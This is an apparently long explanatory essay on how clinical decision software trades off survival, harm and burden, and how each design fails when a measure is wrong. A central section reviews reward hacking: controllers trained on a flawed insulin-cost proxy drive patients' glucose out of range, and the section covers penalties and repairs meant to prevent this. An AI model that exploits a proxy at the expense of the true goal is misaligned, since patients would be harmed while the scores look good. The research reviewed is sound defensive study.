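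Direct comparisons of wish-list, navigated and manual plans for the same patients are hard to find. Kong and colleagues cite recent studies in which plans from their wish-list system were better than manual ones. *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, from May 2026, describes software that automates the whole Pareto process for prostate cancer and is in use at several community clinics. In a small sample, its plans were no worse than manual plans overall, gave most organs a lower dose and needed only minor changes by dosimetrists. Both findings favour automation over trial and error, but they don't show whether automatic planning works better with a ranking or a set of sliders.

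### Patients and the sliders

None of these navigation studies let patients move the sliders. The nearest is a simulation from 2017 by Rønde, Wee and colleagues, in *Feasibility of preference-driven radiotherapy dose treatment planning to support shared decision making*. They made four plans for each of 22 past patients with anal cancer, to represent different preferences that a patient and doctor might have:

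| Preference | Bowel receiving at least 45 Gy (cm³) | Bladder receiving at least 35 Gy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| High tumour dose | 482 | 73.8 |
| Lower tumour dose | 248 | 63.6 |
| Lower tumour dose, protect bladder | 285 | 44.6 |
| Lower tumour dose, protect bowel | 229 | 72.2 |

These medians show plenty of room for choice, although the amount varied a lot between patients. For early tumours, the researchers estimated that the lower dose would reduce the chance of controlling the cancer for two years by less than 1%. Many patients would probably want to hear about that option.

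Fifteen sliders labelled in grays, as in the brain tumour study, would be a poor way to offer patients a choice about radiation, but patients have made simpler choices. *Employing the therapeutic operating characteristic (TOC) graph for individualised dose prescription* cites a trial that offered men with prostate cancer a choice between two doses. *Patient explicit consideration of tradeoffs* (2020) describes an exercise that asked people with rectal cancer who were deciding whether to have radiotherapy to weigh a lower chance of the cancer returning against incontinence and sexual problems. In a survey by van Hienen, Offermann and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the care gap*, 88.3% of radiotherapy patients preferred to share decisions with their doctor, but 23.1% said they hadn't experienced a choice.

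### What carries over to other treatments

Radiotherapy planners can calculate the result of a plan, at least as a dose, before anyone receives it. In brachytherapy the calculation is

*d* = *Gt*

where *t* lists how long the source stays at each position, and *G* gives the dose per second that each point in the body receives from each position. A planner can therefore reject a hundred bad plans without harming anybody. For sepsis, researchers have to infer the results of an untried policy from old records, with the large errors described earlier. Sliders would work on such estimates too, but they would make the options look much more certain than they are. Most drugs can't be blended like radiation plans either, so navigation between a few stored options would often pass through treatments that don't exist.

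Wheeler and colleagues' calibration method may transfer better. With an insulin controller, for example, clinicians and patients could explore trade-offs on a few typical days, and the software could apply them afterwards. This would still require a good model of how the patient responds to insulin.

Even in radiotherapy, an accurate dose calculation doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of harm. The studies of competing planning methods measured doses, preferences and time, and at most predicted side effects from the dose. They didn't follow patients to see who became ill. Rønde and colleagues say that nobody could yet calculate how much their changes in dose would alter a patient's risk of bowel or bladder damage. Schubert, Teichert and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-level Multi-criteria Optimization for Risk-informed Radiotherapy*, criticise ordinary navigation for using the same dose criteria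 for everyone. If a doctor can compare plans only by dose, two patients with identical lung doses look equally safe, even if one is far more likely to develop lung inflammation. Their method for lung cancer adds each patient's predicted risk of this inflammation to the trade-offs a doctor can explore.

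## How each design fares when a measure is wrong

The worked example has so far treated every figure in its table as correct. Hospitals take such figures from trials, old records and predictive models, and some of them will be wrong. Suppose the records have missed more than half the serious harm from treatment A, so the software has a figure of 9% instead of 20%. Or suppose the harm figure is right, but the software puts A's survival at 95% when only 80% of patients live through the year. With correct figures, the weighted sum, the 10% limit on harm and the lexical rule with three points of slack all choose B. With each error, the designs give these results:

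| Design | A's harm recorded as 9% | A's survival recorded as 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | A | A |
| 10% limit on harm, then best survival | A | B |
| Survival first, 3 points of slack, then least harm | A | A |
| Minimum levels for all three outcomes | B or C | B or C |
| Pareto set | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |

The false harm figure raises A's weighted score from 84.8 to 87.0, above B's 85.2, and brings A under the 10% limit on harm. The lexical rule compares A and B on harm, and A now appears one point better. The satisficing rule still rejects A because A's 12 treatment days a month exceed the maximum of 10. Hard constraints would also reject A if the hospital limited treatment days as well as harm, because the error affects only the harm test.

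With the false survival figure, A's weighted score is 89.8. The lexical rule measures slack from the highest recorded survival, so the minimum survival rises to 92% and only A remains. The patient receives A, whose true survival is eight percentage points lower than B's and whose harm is twice as high. The 10% limit and the minimum levels both exclude A because of its harm, which is recorded correctly.

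The Pareto set includes A in both cases. In the first, A belongs there, though the harm figure shown beside it is wrong. In the second, A doesn't belong, because B, C and E all dominate it once its survival is corrected to 80%. The display therefore makes an inferior treatment look like the best choice for anyone who cares mainly about survival. A doctor who knows the drug might question a survival rate of 95% more readily than a total score of 89.8.

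The designs also differ in how much worse an error can make the outcome. In a weighted sum, overstating one treatment's score can't lose the patient more than the amount of the overstatement, measured by the same weights. The harm error inflates A's score by 2.2 points, and choosing A instead of B loses 0.4. The survival error inflates it by 15 points, and the loss is 10.4. With a limit, the loss can be much larger than the error. Take the earlier case of two treatments, one with 90% survival and 11% harm, the other with 60% survival and 10% harm. If the first treatment's true harm is 10% but is recorded as 11%, a 10% limit rules it out, and a one-point error lowers survival by 30 points. This is a reason to prefer the weighted sum when errors are small, though a large error in a single figure is a reason to prefer separate limits.

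### When a wrong measure counts as exploited

Not every bad choice based on a wrong figure is proxy exploitation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it by comparison with a base policy, which is how people or machines behave before anyone optimises the proxy. They call a reward a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, *r*, is above zero across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

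J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

where π is the optimised policy, π₀ the base policy, R the true reward and J the average reward a policy earns.

The correlation requirement excludes scores that never tracked the true reward, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy distinguishes exploitation from merely suboptimal performance, since a policy can fall well short of the best and still improve on ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an earlier definition was too strict to be useful because it treated a proxy as safe only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward.

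Only one of the two errors in the worked example leads to reward hacking under this definition. Ordinary care here means, as for the quantilizer, that doctors give A to 10% of these patients, B to 40%, C to 30%, D to 15% and E to 5%. The default weights define the true reward. When only the harm figure is wrong, the true score is 83.1 on average for ordinary care and 84.8 for giving everyone A. Giving everyone A isn't reward hacking in this case because it scores better than ordinary care, even though it scores worse than B and doubles the risk of serious harm compared with B. When the survival figure is wrong, the true score is 82.1 on average for ordinary care and 74.8 for A. This is reward hacking because A scores worse than ordinary care and the faulty scores still correlate with the true ones, at 0.14.

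If doctors gave A to 1% of patients and B to 49%, the correlation would be much stronger, at 0.85, but the software would still choose A. A score can match the truth closely in past records and still be badly wrong about a treatment that doctors rarely give, because that treatment has little effect on the correlation.

### The insulin experiment

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition of a proxy on a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. A controller reads the patient's glucose and sets the insulin dose. The true reward measured the patient's health, and the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. The base controller was a neural network that imitated a conventional controller with clinically tuned settings. Under that controller, the proxy and the true reward were correlated, so the cost measure met the definition.

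They then trained controllers on the proxy, with and without a penalty for departing from the base controller's behaviour. One kind of penalty compared only the doses that the two controllers would give at the same glucose level. Another compared the states that patients actually reached, and a third compared states and doses together. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands, with the best penalty strength of those tested:

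| Controller | True reward |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |
| Proxy, close in states and doses | −47.6 |
| Proxy, close in states only | −54.7 |
| Base controller | −72.6 |
| Proxy, close in doses only | −74.8 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy made the result more than eight times as bad as the base controller's. With the penalty on states and doses together, optimising the same proxy produced a clear improvement, about 86% as large as the one from training on the true reward. So a faulty measure can still be useful if something limits how far the software optimises it.

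Keeping doses close to those of ordinary care failed because small changes add up. The controller gave slightly less insulin at each step, which saved money and looked much like ordinary care, but glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. If each reduced dose leaves the next five-minute reading 1 mg/dL higher than it would have been, and nothing corrects the drift, glucose is 96 mg/dL too high after eight hours, though no single dose looked unusual. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement. The guardian in OGSRL, the constrained sepsis policy, restricts patient states as well as treatments for a similar reason. The distinction between restricting actions and restricting states disappears for software that makes only one recommendation per patient, because it makes no later decision that the first treatment could affect.

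### How much a proxy can guarantee

The case for the penalty rests on a lower bound. Let *T* be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and *P* its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under ordinary behaviour. Then

*T* ≥ (*P* − √((1 − *r*²)·χ²)) ÷ *r*

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy departs from ordinary behaviour (the base policy). For each combination of state and action, the calculation divides its frequency under the new policy by its frequency under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. It is 0 when the two policies are identical. A policy that always gives a treatment doctors give half the time has a χ² of 1, and a quantilizer restricted to the top tenth of ordinary care has a χ² of at most 9.

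Part of the proxy follows the true reward, and the rest is error that averages out under the base policy. An optimised policy can favour cases where the error raises the proxy, but it can gain at most the square-root term in the bound this way. That term grows as the policy moves away from the base policy and shrinks as the correlation between the proxy and the true reward rises.

In the example with the false survival figure, suppose again that doctors give A to 1% of patients and B to 49%, so *r* is 0.85. On the faulty scores, A is 2.4 standard deviations better than ordinary care and B only 0.74. But always giving A has a χ² of 99, and always giving B has a χ² of about 1. The bound is −3.2 for A and +0.25 for B. If the software had to give everyone the same treatment and picked the one with the best guarantee instead of the best score, it would pick B, even if no one had noticed the error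 in A's survival figure.

Using the bound requires knowing *r*, however, and that requires the true outcome for a sample of ordinary care. The bound also doesn't apply to actions never taken in ordinary care. In practice, the software has to estimate χ² too. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second neural network to estimate, from a patient's state and dose, which of the two controllers had produced them. The penalty increased with the network's confidence that a case came from the new controller.

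### Later work on the same test

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) treats the true reward as unknown and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. On the insulin test, the resulting controller scored −48.2, against −49.7 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method and −79.7 for the base controller as measured in this study. Training the second network more thoroughly was alone enough to bring the older method to −48.3. The new method's clear advantage was on the worst-case score it was designed to improve, so it offers more protection if the true reward differs from the one in the simulator.

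The results for the assumed correlation are more important. Liu and colleagues object that the earlier work chose its penalty strength using the true reward, which nobody has in practice. They instead chose the correlation by worst-case score, and settled on 0.9. But when they assumed 0.1, the true reward fell to −169.3, and every setting up to 0.6 did worse than the base controller. The best true reward, −33.3, came at 0.8 rather than at the 0.9 they selected.

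Assuming a weaker correlation should make the method more cautious, but caution alone wouldn't explain a controller twice as bad as the one it was supposed to stay near. The estimate of the distance between the two was probably wrong. Liu and colleagues report that the second network was hard to train on the insulin task and may have missed rare events. A hospital relying on this kind of safeguard would therefore need to test the distance estimate as carefully as the policy itself.

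Designers can also try to repair a bad proxy instead of limiting how hard the software optimises it. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill trained a controller on the faulty proxy, then had a simulated person compare its results with those of a reference controller. The software used the answers to learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowered the score of behaviour the proxy had overrated. It then trained a new controller and repeated the process.

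On the insulin test, the repaired proxy led to better results than the reference controller and the rival methods. But when the researchers trained new controllers on it for much longer than during the repair, the results eventually got worse. The repair had corrected for the mistakes that the earlier controllers made, but longer training apparently led to new ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training for about as long as during the repair. Their simulated person judged by the true reward, with some random error, so a doctor comparing two long records of insulin doses might judge less accurately.

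### Outcomes that nobody listed

A measure can also be missing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). Resources are limited, so improving some attributes eventually means giving up others. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which indefinitely optimising any such incomplete objective drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Taking resources away from an omitted attribute doesn't lower the objective, so the optimiser keeps shifting them to the included attributes.

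A short list of treatments limits the damage from leaving out a measure. If the designer of the worked example forgot about harm, the weighted sum would choose A, which has a 20% risk of harm, and none of the five treatments is riskier. If the list also included the new drug from the discussion of slack, with 92% survival and a 30% risk of harm, the weighted sum would choose that drug, provided it took no more treatment days than A. Each further drug with slightly better survival but more harm would make the result worse again. Radiotherapy software chooses among thousands of machine settings, so leaving an organ off the list of objectives could expose it to far more radiation than any planner intended.

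Each of the five designs starts from a list of outcomes, so none by itself protects an outcome missing from that list. A satisficing rule is less likely than a maximiser to choose the treatment that is worst for the missing outcome, but it can still do so.

Some safeguards against a wrong measure prevent harm but bring little improvement, as Laidlaw and colleagues found in a simulator of COVID-19 lockdowns. The proxy reward counted infections and changes in restrictions but left out the political cost of lockdown. Optimising it produced strict restrictions even when few people were infected, and the true reward fell from −12.3 under the base policy to −29.6. The best of the penalties for departing from the base policy brought it back to −10.2, a small improvement on the base policy, while training on the true reward reached −2.7. The penalties kept the software near ordinary behaviour but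 gave it no way to learn about the missing political cost.

Liu and colleagues used the same simulator to separate the effects of wrong weights from those of missing outcomes. One version of their method guards against any plausible set of weights on the outcomes in the proxy. Under the worst such weights, its policy was 0.65 standard deviations better than ordinary behaviour. When the worst case could also include political cost, which the proxy omits, the policy was 0.17 standard deviations worse. It still did better than the base policy on the simulator's true reward, so the policy lost its worst-case protection but did not fail in the test itself. Allowing for every possible weight on the listed outcomes therefore doesn't necessarily protect against outcomes the designers forgot.

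Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine's objective can refer to the whole state of the world, for example by discouraging changes to attributes nobody has mentioned, or the person can revise the objective as results come in. The penalties in the insulin experiment resemble the first remedy, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repairs resemble the second.

### Whether limits only move the problem

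Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that constraints can prevent misbehaviour when a reward is flawed, but they object that this only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. A limit on the time that glucose spends outside the healthy range would have blocked the worst insulin controller, but a designer who thought of that limit could have put glucose into the reward instead.

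Replacing a weight with a limit moves the problem to choosing the limit, which can be easier if clinicians have good evidence for a threshold. If a reward gives glucose slightly too little weight relative to money, a large enough saving outweighs any amount of illness. With a limit on glucose, an error in the value of money can't push glucose past the dangerous level, to the extent that the software measures and predicts glucose correctly.

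However, searching for the best treatment within a limit tends to find treatments whose harm the records understate. Suppose a treatment truly harms 12% of patients and the estimate comes from 200 people. The estimate has about a 23% chance of being 10% or less, which would let the treatment pass a 10% limit. If five such treatments are tested separately, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. If one does, and all five have better survival than the treatments truly within the limit, the software will choose a treatment that passed by luck. A safety margin reduces this risk.

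How much error an added outcome introduces depends on the design. In a weighted sum, independent errors partly cancel. If A's survival and harm figures each came from 1,000 patients, the standard error of its survival figure alone would be 0.95 points. Adding harm at the default weight would raise the standard error of the score to only 0.98.

Suppose a system sets separate minimums on three measures, and each measure has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of making an unacceptable result look acceptable. A treatment that should fail all three minimums then has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. But if each measure also has a 10% chance of making an acceptable result look unacceptable, a treatment that should pass all three has a 27% chance of being excluded, or 41% with five measures. The Pareto set has nearly the opposite weakness, because one overstated figure can be enough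 to keep a dominated treatment on the display, and every extra outcome adds another chance for this to happen.

These calculations assume independent errors, which is optimistic when all the figures come from the same records. If patients who do badly on A stop coming to the clinic and nobody traces them, A's survival rate will look too high and its harm rate too low, so A could pass both tests because of a single fault. A second measure protects patients best when its data come from a different source.

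### People who work to the threshold

A threshold can change how people behave and what they record. In 2004 the English health service began requiring hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, which the government lowered to 95% in 2010. The proxy was reasonable, since long waits are unpleasant and can be dangerous. But the target gave staff no reason to see someone in two hours instead of three, or to hurry once a patient had waited more than four.

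*Time Patients Spend in the Emergency Department* (Mason and colleagues, 2012) found that departures bunched just before the limit. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes more deliberate responses. Some patients waited in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them in time. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations in the week officials measured performance. Inspectors found that some ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under a separate eight-minute target.

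Yet the four-hour target may have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. They concluded that it shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%, but also led doctors to admit more people to hospital. If their model of what would have happened without the target is right, and if survival is the true outcome, the target doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, even though people gamed it.

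A similar incentive could arise unintentionally in treatment software. A policy that also decides when to order blood tests can reduce the number of high lactate readings by ordering fewer tests. A limit on the proportion of readings above the threshold would have the same problem if the policy learned to test only when lactate was likely to be low. Designers can counter this by fixing the testing schedule or estimating lactate between tests, but they have to notice the problem first. A weighted penalty for each high reading would also encourage the policy to avoid testing. If the penalty depended on the measured level, it would at least give the policy some reason to lower lactate even below the threshold.

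### Cost as a stand-in for need

Some proxies fail even when nobody games them and patients are treated as usual. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied software that American health systems used to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs and treated high costs as a sign of high need. Patients with greater needs do tend to have higher costs, but less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

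Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups, so testing its accuracy at that task would have revealed little wrong.

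Staying close to ordinary care would not have solved this, because the bias came from ordinary care. The software learned from past spending, which was already lower for Black patients. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition could also miss the problem. If the software identified sick patients better on average than doctors had before, it would count as an improvement, even if one group received far less help than its illness warranted.

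Changing the form of the objective wouldn't have helped either, as long as cost remained the only measure of need. Admitting only patients above a minimum cost to the programme excludes the same people as ranking patients by cost, and a display with cost on one axis makes them look healthier than they are. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. They could detect the fault because they had separate records of illness to compare with the costs.

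## Who makes the trade-off

Correcting a wrong measure doesn't settle how much harm a patient should accept for two more points of survival. Somebody has to decide that, and the five designs differ in who usually does so and when:

| Design | What designers or committees usually fix beforehand | What remains at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar utility | The weights | Accepting or refusing the result |
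| Hard constraints | The limits | Accepting or refusing the result |
| Lexical priorities | The order and the slack | Accepting or refusing the result |
| Pareto set | The list of outcomes | A choice among all treatments that no other dominates |
| Satisficing | The minimum levels or the margin | A choice among the acceptable treatments, if the software shows them |

Returning a set of treatments leaves a real choice, but only among those not ruled out by earlier decisions about which outcomes to list and how big a difference matters.

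A patient can also set the numbers herself. The software could ask her for the highest risk of serious harm she would accept, then pick the treatment with the best survival within that limit. It would pick A for a limit of 20% or more, B for 10% to just under 20%, C for 4% to just under 10%, and D for 1% to just under 4%. She could reach the same four treatments by choosing her own weights or slack on survival. So software that returns one treatment can leave the trade-off to the patient if it asks her. She may need to try several answers, though, because someone who says 9% probably doesn't know that 10% would have raised her chance of survival by four percentage points.

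### The argument for value-flexible software

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argues that software with built-in values threatens shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), and ranked the treatments within each colour. Her argument has five steps:

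1. The best treatment depends on what the patient values as well as on the clinical facts.
2. Patients value different things, and some care about more than living as long as possible. Two patients with the same disease may therefore have different best treatments.
3. Respecting a patient's autonomy means letting her own values determine how the treatments rank.
4. Watson ranked treatments by a single value, longer life, which the patient hadn't chosen and the software didn't state.
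5. Watson's ranking therefore failed to respect her autonomy, and she and her doctor could easily mistake it for the correct answer.

McDougall warns that if value judgements are "fixed and covert", medicine may return to paternalism, with the computer's recommendation replacing the doctor's judgement of what is best for the patient.

McDougall argues that a patient's values should shape the decision from the start. She doesn't think it is enough for doctor and patient to discuss values after they see a ranking made by someone else, which is how IBM advertised the product. She thinks the problem is worse when the software recommends only one treatment. She concedes that doctors often fall short of ideal shared decisions without any software, but says that people who develop new technology should aim for the ideal.

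Most of the disagreement concerns the third step. A weaker version would be that the patient's values should determine which treatment she gets. If she reads the whole list, sees the likely results of each treatment and picks an amber one because it suits her, it's hard to see how the original order has left her worse off. The stronger version matters in practice if people tend to stay close to the order they are given, and McDougall doesn't test whether they do.

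Watson's values were also less clear than the fourth step suggests. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) reports that the ranking used statistics on disease-free survival (time alive without the cancer returning). A drug can delay a relapse without lengthening life, so a patient who wanted only to live as long as possible could also have found the ranking wrong for her.

McDougall's remedy is value-flexible design. It builds on value-sensitive design, in which developers investigate and try to support the values of the people a technology affects. She objects that this older approach mostly concerns shared values, whereas treatment software should respond to each patient's own. A weighted sum would meet her demand if the patient set the weights, and so would a constraint if the patient set the limit. An unranked Pareto set meets it only partly, because it avoids imposing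 anyone's priorities without using the patient's, and the screen still has to show some treatment first.

### Thresholds in diagnosis

The same reasoning applies to software that makes a diagnosis. A program that reads mammograms can estimate the probability *p* that cancer is present. Someone must decide how high *p* has to be before the clinic calls the woman back for further tests, usually a biopsy. A low threshold causes more false alarms, and a high one causes more missed cancers. If one missed cancer is as bad as *k* unnecessary recalls, a recall is worthwhile when

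*p*·*k* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

A 2% recall threshold implies that one missed cancer is as bad as 49 unnecessary recalls, while a 10% threshold implies that it is as bad as nine. A woman with a 5% probability of cancer is recalled under the first threshold but not the second. If the developer builds in one threshold, the same ratio applies to every woman, although some dread an unnecessary operation and others dread a missed tumour. If the screen shows only "recall" or "no recall", neither the woman nor her doctor can see that someone chose this ratio.

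Developers can instead show the probability and let the woman and her doctor decide, or ask about her attitude to risk, as investment advisers do with their clients, and calculate a threshold from her answers. Neither is easy. Many patients haven't heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, so they can't weigh it against a missed tumour. Their answers may also depend on how the questions are worded. An exact probability can look more precise than the training data justify, in which case a range would be less misleading. Some patients will have no preference, so the software still needs a sensible default threshold. The argument therefore applies only to a threshold that nobody can see or change.

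### Advice or decision

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, and had overlooked how machine learning could use large amounts of data to personalise treatment. He also said she had failed to distinguish evidence-based advice from making a decision. On this view, Watson only gave advice, and the oncologist and patient still made the decision.

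The point about personalised medicine does not address McDougall's concern. Better predictions can show which drug is likely to give a particular woman the longest life, but not whether that is what she most wants. The distinction between advice and decision is more important, because a patient can ignore advice. But advice can also contain a trade-off. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* points out that Watson's three categories already involved value judgements, since courses of chemotherapy can differ in both comfort and length of life.

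Di Nucci's later chapter with Jensen and Tupasela comes closer to McDougall's position. Di Nucci and colleagues say that Watson supported oncologists partly by answering their question itself, so its influence could range from very little to full control. They also worry that IBM's choice of disease-free survival turned a contested aim into the default. A doctor who says "It's what Watson recommends" refers the patient to an authority she can't question. McDougall denied predicting disaster, writing in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) that such systems bring both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making.

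In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes distinguish two ways software might affect a patient's autonomy. How Watson presented its results could affect decisional autonomy, the ability to decide in line with one's own values. For example, a green label might persuade a patient that there is nothing left to decide. How Watson produced its knowledge could affect practical autonomy, the ability to act on that decision, since a system trained by doctors at one hospital might leave out the treatment she wants.

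They also suggest testing for value-congruence, meaning whether patients end up with a treatment that fits their values. The test comes from research on patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos and programs that explain a choice and help people work out what matters to them. It could help settle the argument over McDougall's third step. Researchers could randomly assign patients to see treatments ranked by survival, ranked by their own answers, or unranked, and count how many in each group chose a treatment that fit their values. If the list ranked by survival did as well as the others, the order would matter much less than McDougall fears.

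### What people do with a choice

Some decision aids estimate a patient's preferences from her answers to a series of hypothetical choices. Patients generally find these tools usable, if sometimes complicated, but the evidence that they lead to better decisions is limited and mixed.

Research on Watson mostly measured how often it agreed with doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of Watson and reports that its agreement with hospital cancer teams ranged from 23% to 96%. In two early studies that Di Nucci and colleagues examined, Watson was counted as agreeing if the doctors chose any of its green or amber treatments. Putting more treatments in those two groups makes agreement more likely, so a high figure may partly reflect long lists.

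Di Nucci and colleagues add that agreement with doctors can't justify handing the decision to software. The software would have to perform better than doctors, which means it would sometimes have to disagree with them. For a trade-off between survival and harm, it's also unclear what performing better would mean, apart from fitting the patient's own values more closely.

The worked example gives some idea of how well people need to choose. The software could recommend B to everyone, or it could show A, B, C and D. The table gives the result for two patients, each on her own scale:

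| Patient's weights | Everyone gets B | Picks at random from four | Picks her best treatment | Takes the one with the best survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 85.2 | 82.7 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 61.0 | 62.9 | 75.0 | 42.0 |

The first patient loses about 2.5 points by choosing at random. The second patient does slightly better choosing at random than with B, because B suits her badly, and she gains 14 points if she finds the treatment that suits her best. In this example, offering a choice therefore does little harm when a patient chooses at random and helps a lot when a patient's values differ from the designer's.

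A consistent bias is more dangerous. If the software sorts the list by survival and both patients take the first treatment, both get A, and the second patient is 19 points worse off than with B. The order of a list can therefore matter more than whether there is a list. Sorting by treatment days would put D first, which is best for the second patient but leaves the first patient 7.5 points worse off. A designer who doesn't know how strongly people favour the first item should at least vary the order in testing and see whether people's choices change.

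### How language models respond to patients' values

The designer of a weighted sum can publish its weights, but a language model's priorities are usually not written down, so researchers have to infer them from its advice. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePrism, a test made up of 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma has two medically reasonable recommendations, such as keeping a psychiatric patient in hospital by force or letting them go home. Each choice favours some of four values over others: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Two physicians reviewed each case, and the reviewers rejected 60 of the 110 candidates.

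Twenty-five physicians, mostly from American academic hospitals, chose once in each case. Twelve language models answered each case ten times. Chandak and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the answers favour the first option, the entropy is

−*p*·log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*)·log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The median for the physicians was 0.855, about the value for an 18-to-7 split among the 25. The median was 0 for 11 of the 12 models. The models weren't noticeably less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

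This contrast can mislead because it compares disagreement among 25 people with the consistency of one model. A single physician asked the same question ten times might also give the same answer each time. The models' apparent values differed from one another about as much as the physicians' did. The danger comes from using one model everywhere, because a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can get a second opinion, but asking the same model again will probably produce the same advice.

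The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. On average, the models mentioned 86% of the relevant values, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally, before recommending one option. When the instruction to choose was removed, so that a model could leave the decision open, about 99% of the answers still recommended one option. A hospital that wants a language model to return a set of options will therefore probably have to ask for that set explicitly.

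Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the sentences about values in each case and tested three models on the new versions. Rewording these sentences without changing their meaning altered fewer than 9% of the recommendations. Reversing their meaning altered only 23%, though some stability is reasonable because the clinical facts stayed the same.

The researchers also estimated how much weight each model gave to the four values. Four of the models gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. These estimates depend on judgements about which values each option promotes. When other physicians relabelled the options, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The finding about which models were furthest from the physicians changed less. Newer versions of the models may give different results.

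*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested more directly whether models respond to patients' stated preferences. It gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, each with either no stated preference or one of 12 preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. Each model then rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendation from 1 to 5. The models acknowledged the patient's preference every time, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model.

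Basu describes this as 3% to 7% of the largest possible shift, but the paper's figures imply 13% to 27%, because a five-point scale allows a shift of four points. The lower percentages seem to come from dividing by four twice. Even the corrected figures understate how responsive the models were, since a model can move four points only if it starts at one end of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 in both cases, so it could move at most two points in either direction, and its average shift was 1.1. In the conditions where Basu expected a particular direction, DeepSeek-R1 moved that way every time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 62.5% of them.

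Some of the preferences, such as wanting more say in the decision, needn't change how aggressive the treatment is. The study also used only two cases, ran each condition once, and didn't measure how much a good doctor's advice would have changed, so it can't show that the models' advice changed too little. It does suggest that doctors shouldn't be much reassured by a model's statement that it has considered the patient's values, because all four models' responses acknowledged those values every time, including when the advice didn't change as expected.

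Basu then tried six different sets of instructions on one model with the heart case. One required a decision matrix, in which the model scored each treatment on several criteria in light of the patient's values. This is close to asking for a scalar utility with the patient's own weights. The model had moved in the expected direction in four of eight conditions, and did so in five with the matrix. The gain came from one changed answer and was not statistically significant. Telling the model to list the patient's values before reasoning slightly reduced the average shift.

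### Labels for built-in values

Participants in the RAISE Symposium, a meeting on responsible AI in health care, proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels on food. Basu explains that a label would separate values about an individual's care, such as risk tolerance, from values about allocating resources. Basu offers the ratings from the cases without a stated preference as a first attempt at the label's content. In those cases, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

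GPT-5.2's rating was 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case, and Basu concludes that labels should be specific to each field of medicine. That is plausible, but with only one case from each field, the difference could have come from either the specialty or the particular patient. The ValuePrism results are another reason for caution, because a label naming a model's top priority could have changed for half the models when different physicians did the labelling.

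A label could still help a hospital avoid a model whose defaults are far from its patients' wishes. It would be less helpful to someone already using the model. She might learn from it that the model's advice tends to be aggressive, but not what the model would recommend given her own priorities. With a system that has stated weights, a doctor can change *a* or *b* and see the new result.

### The American rule on lists of options

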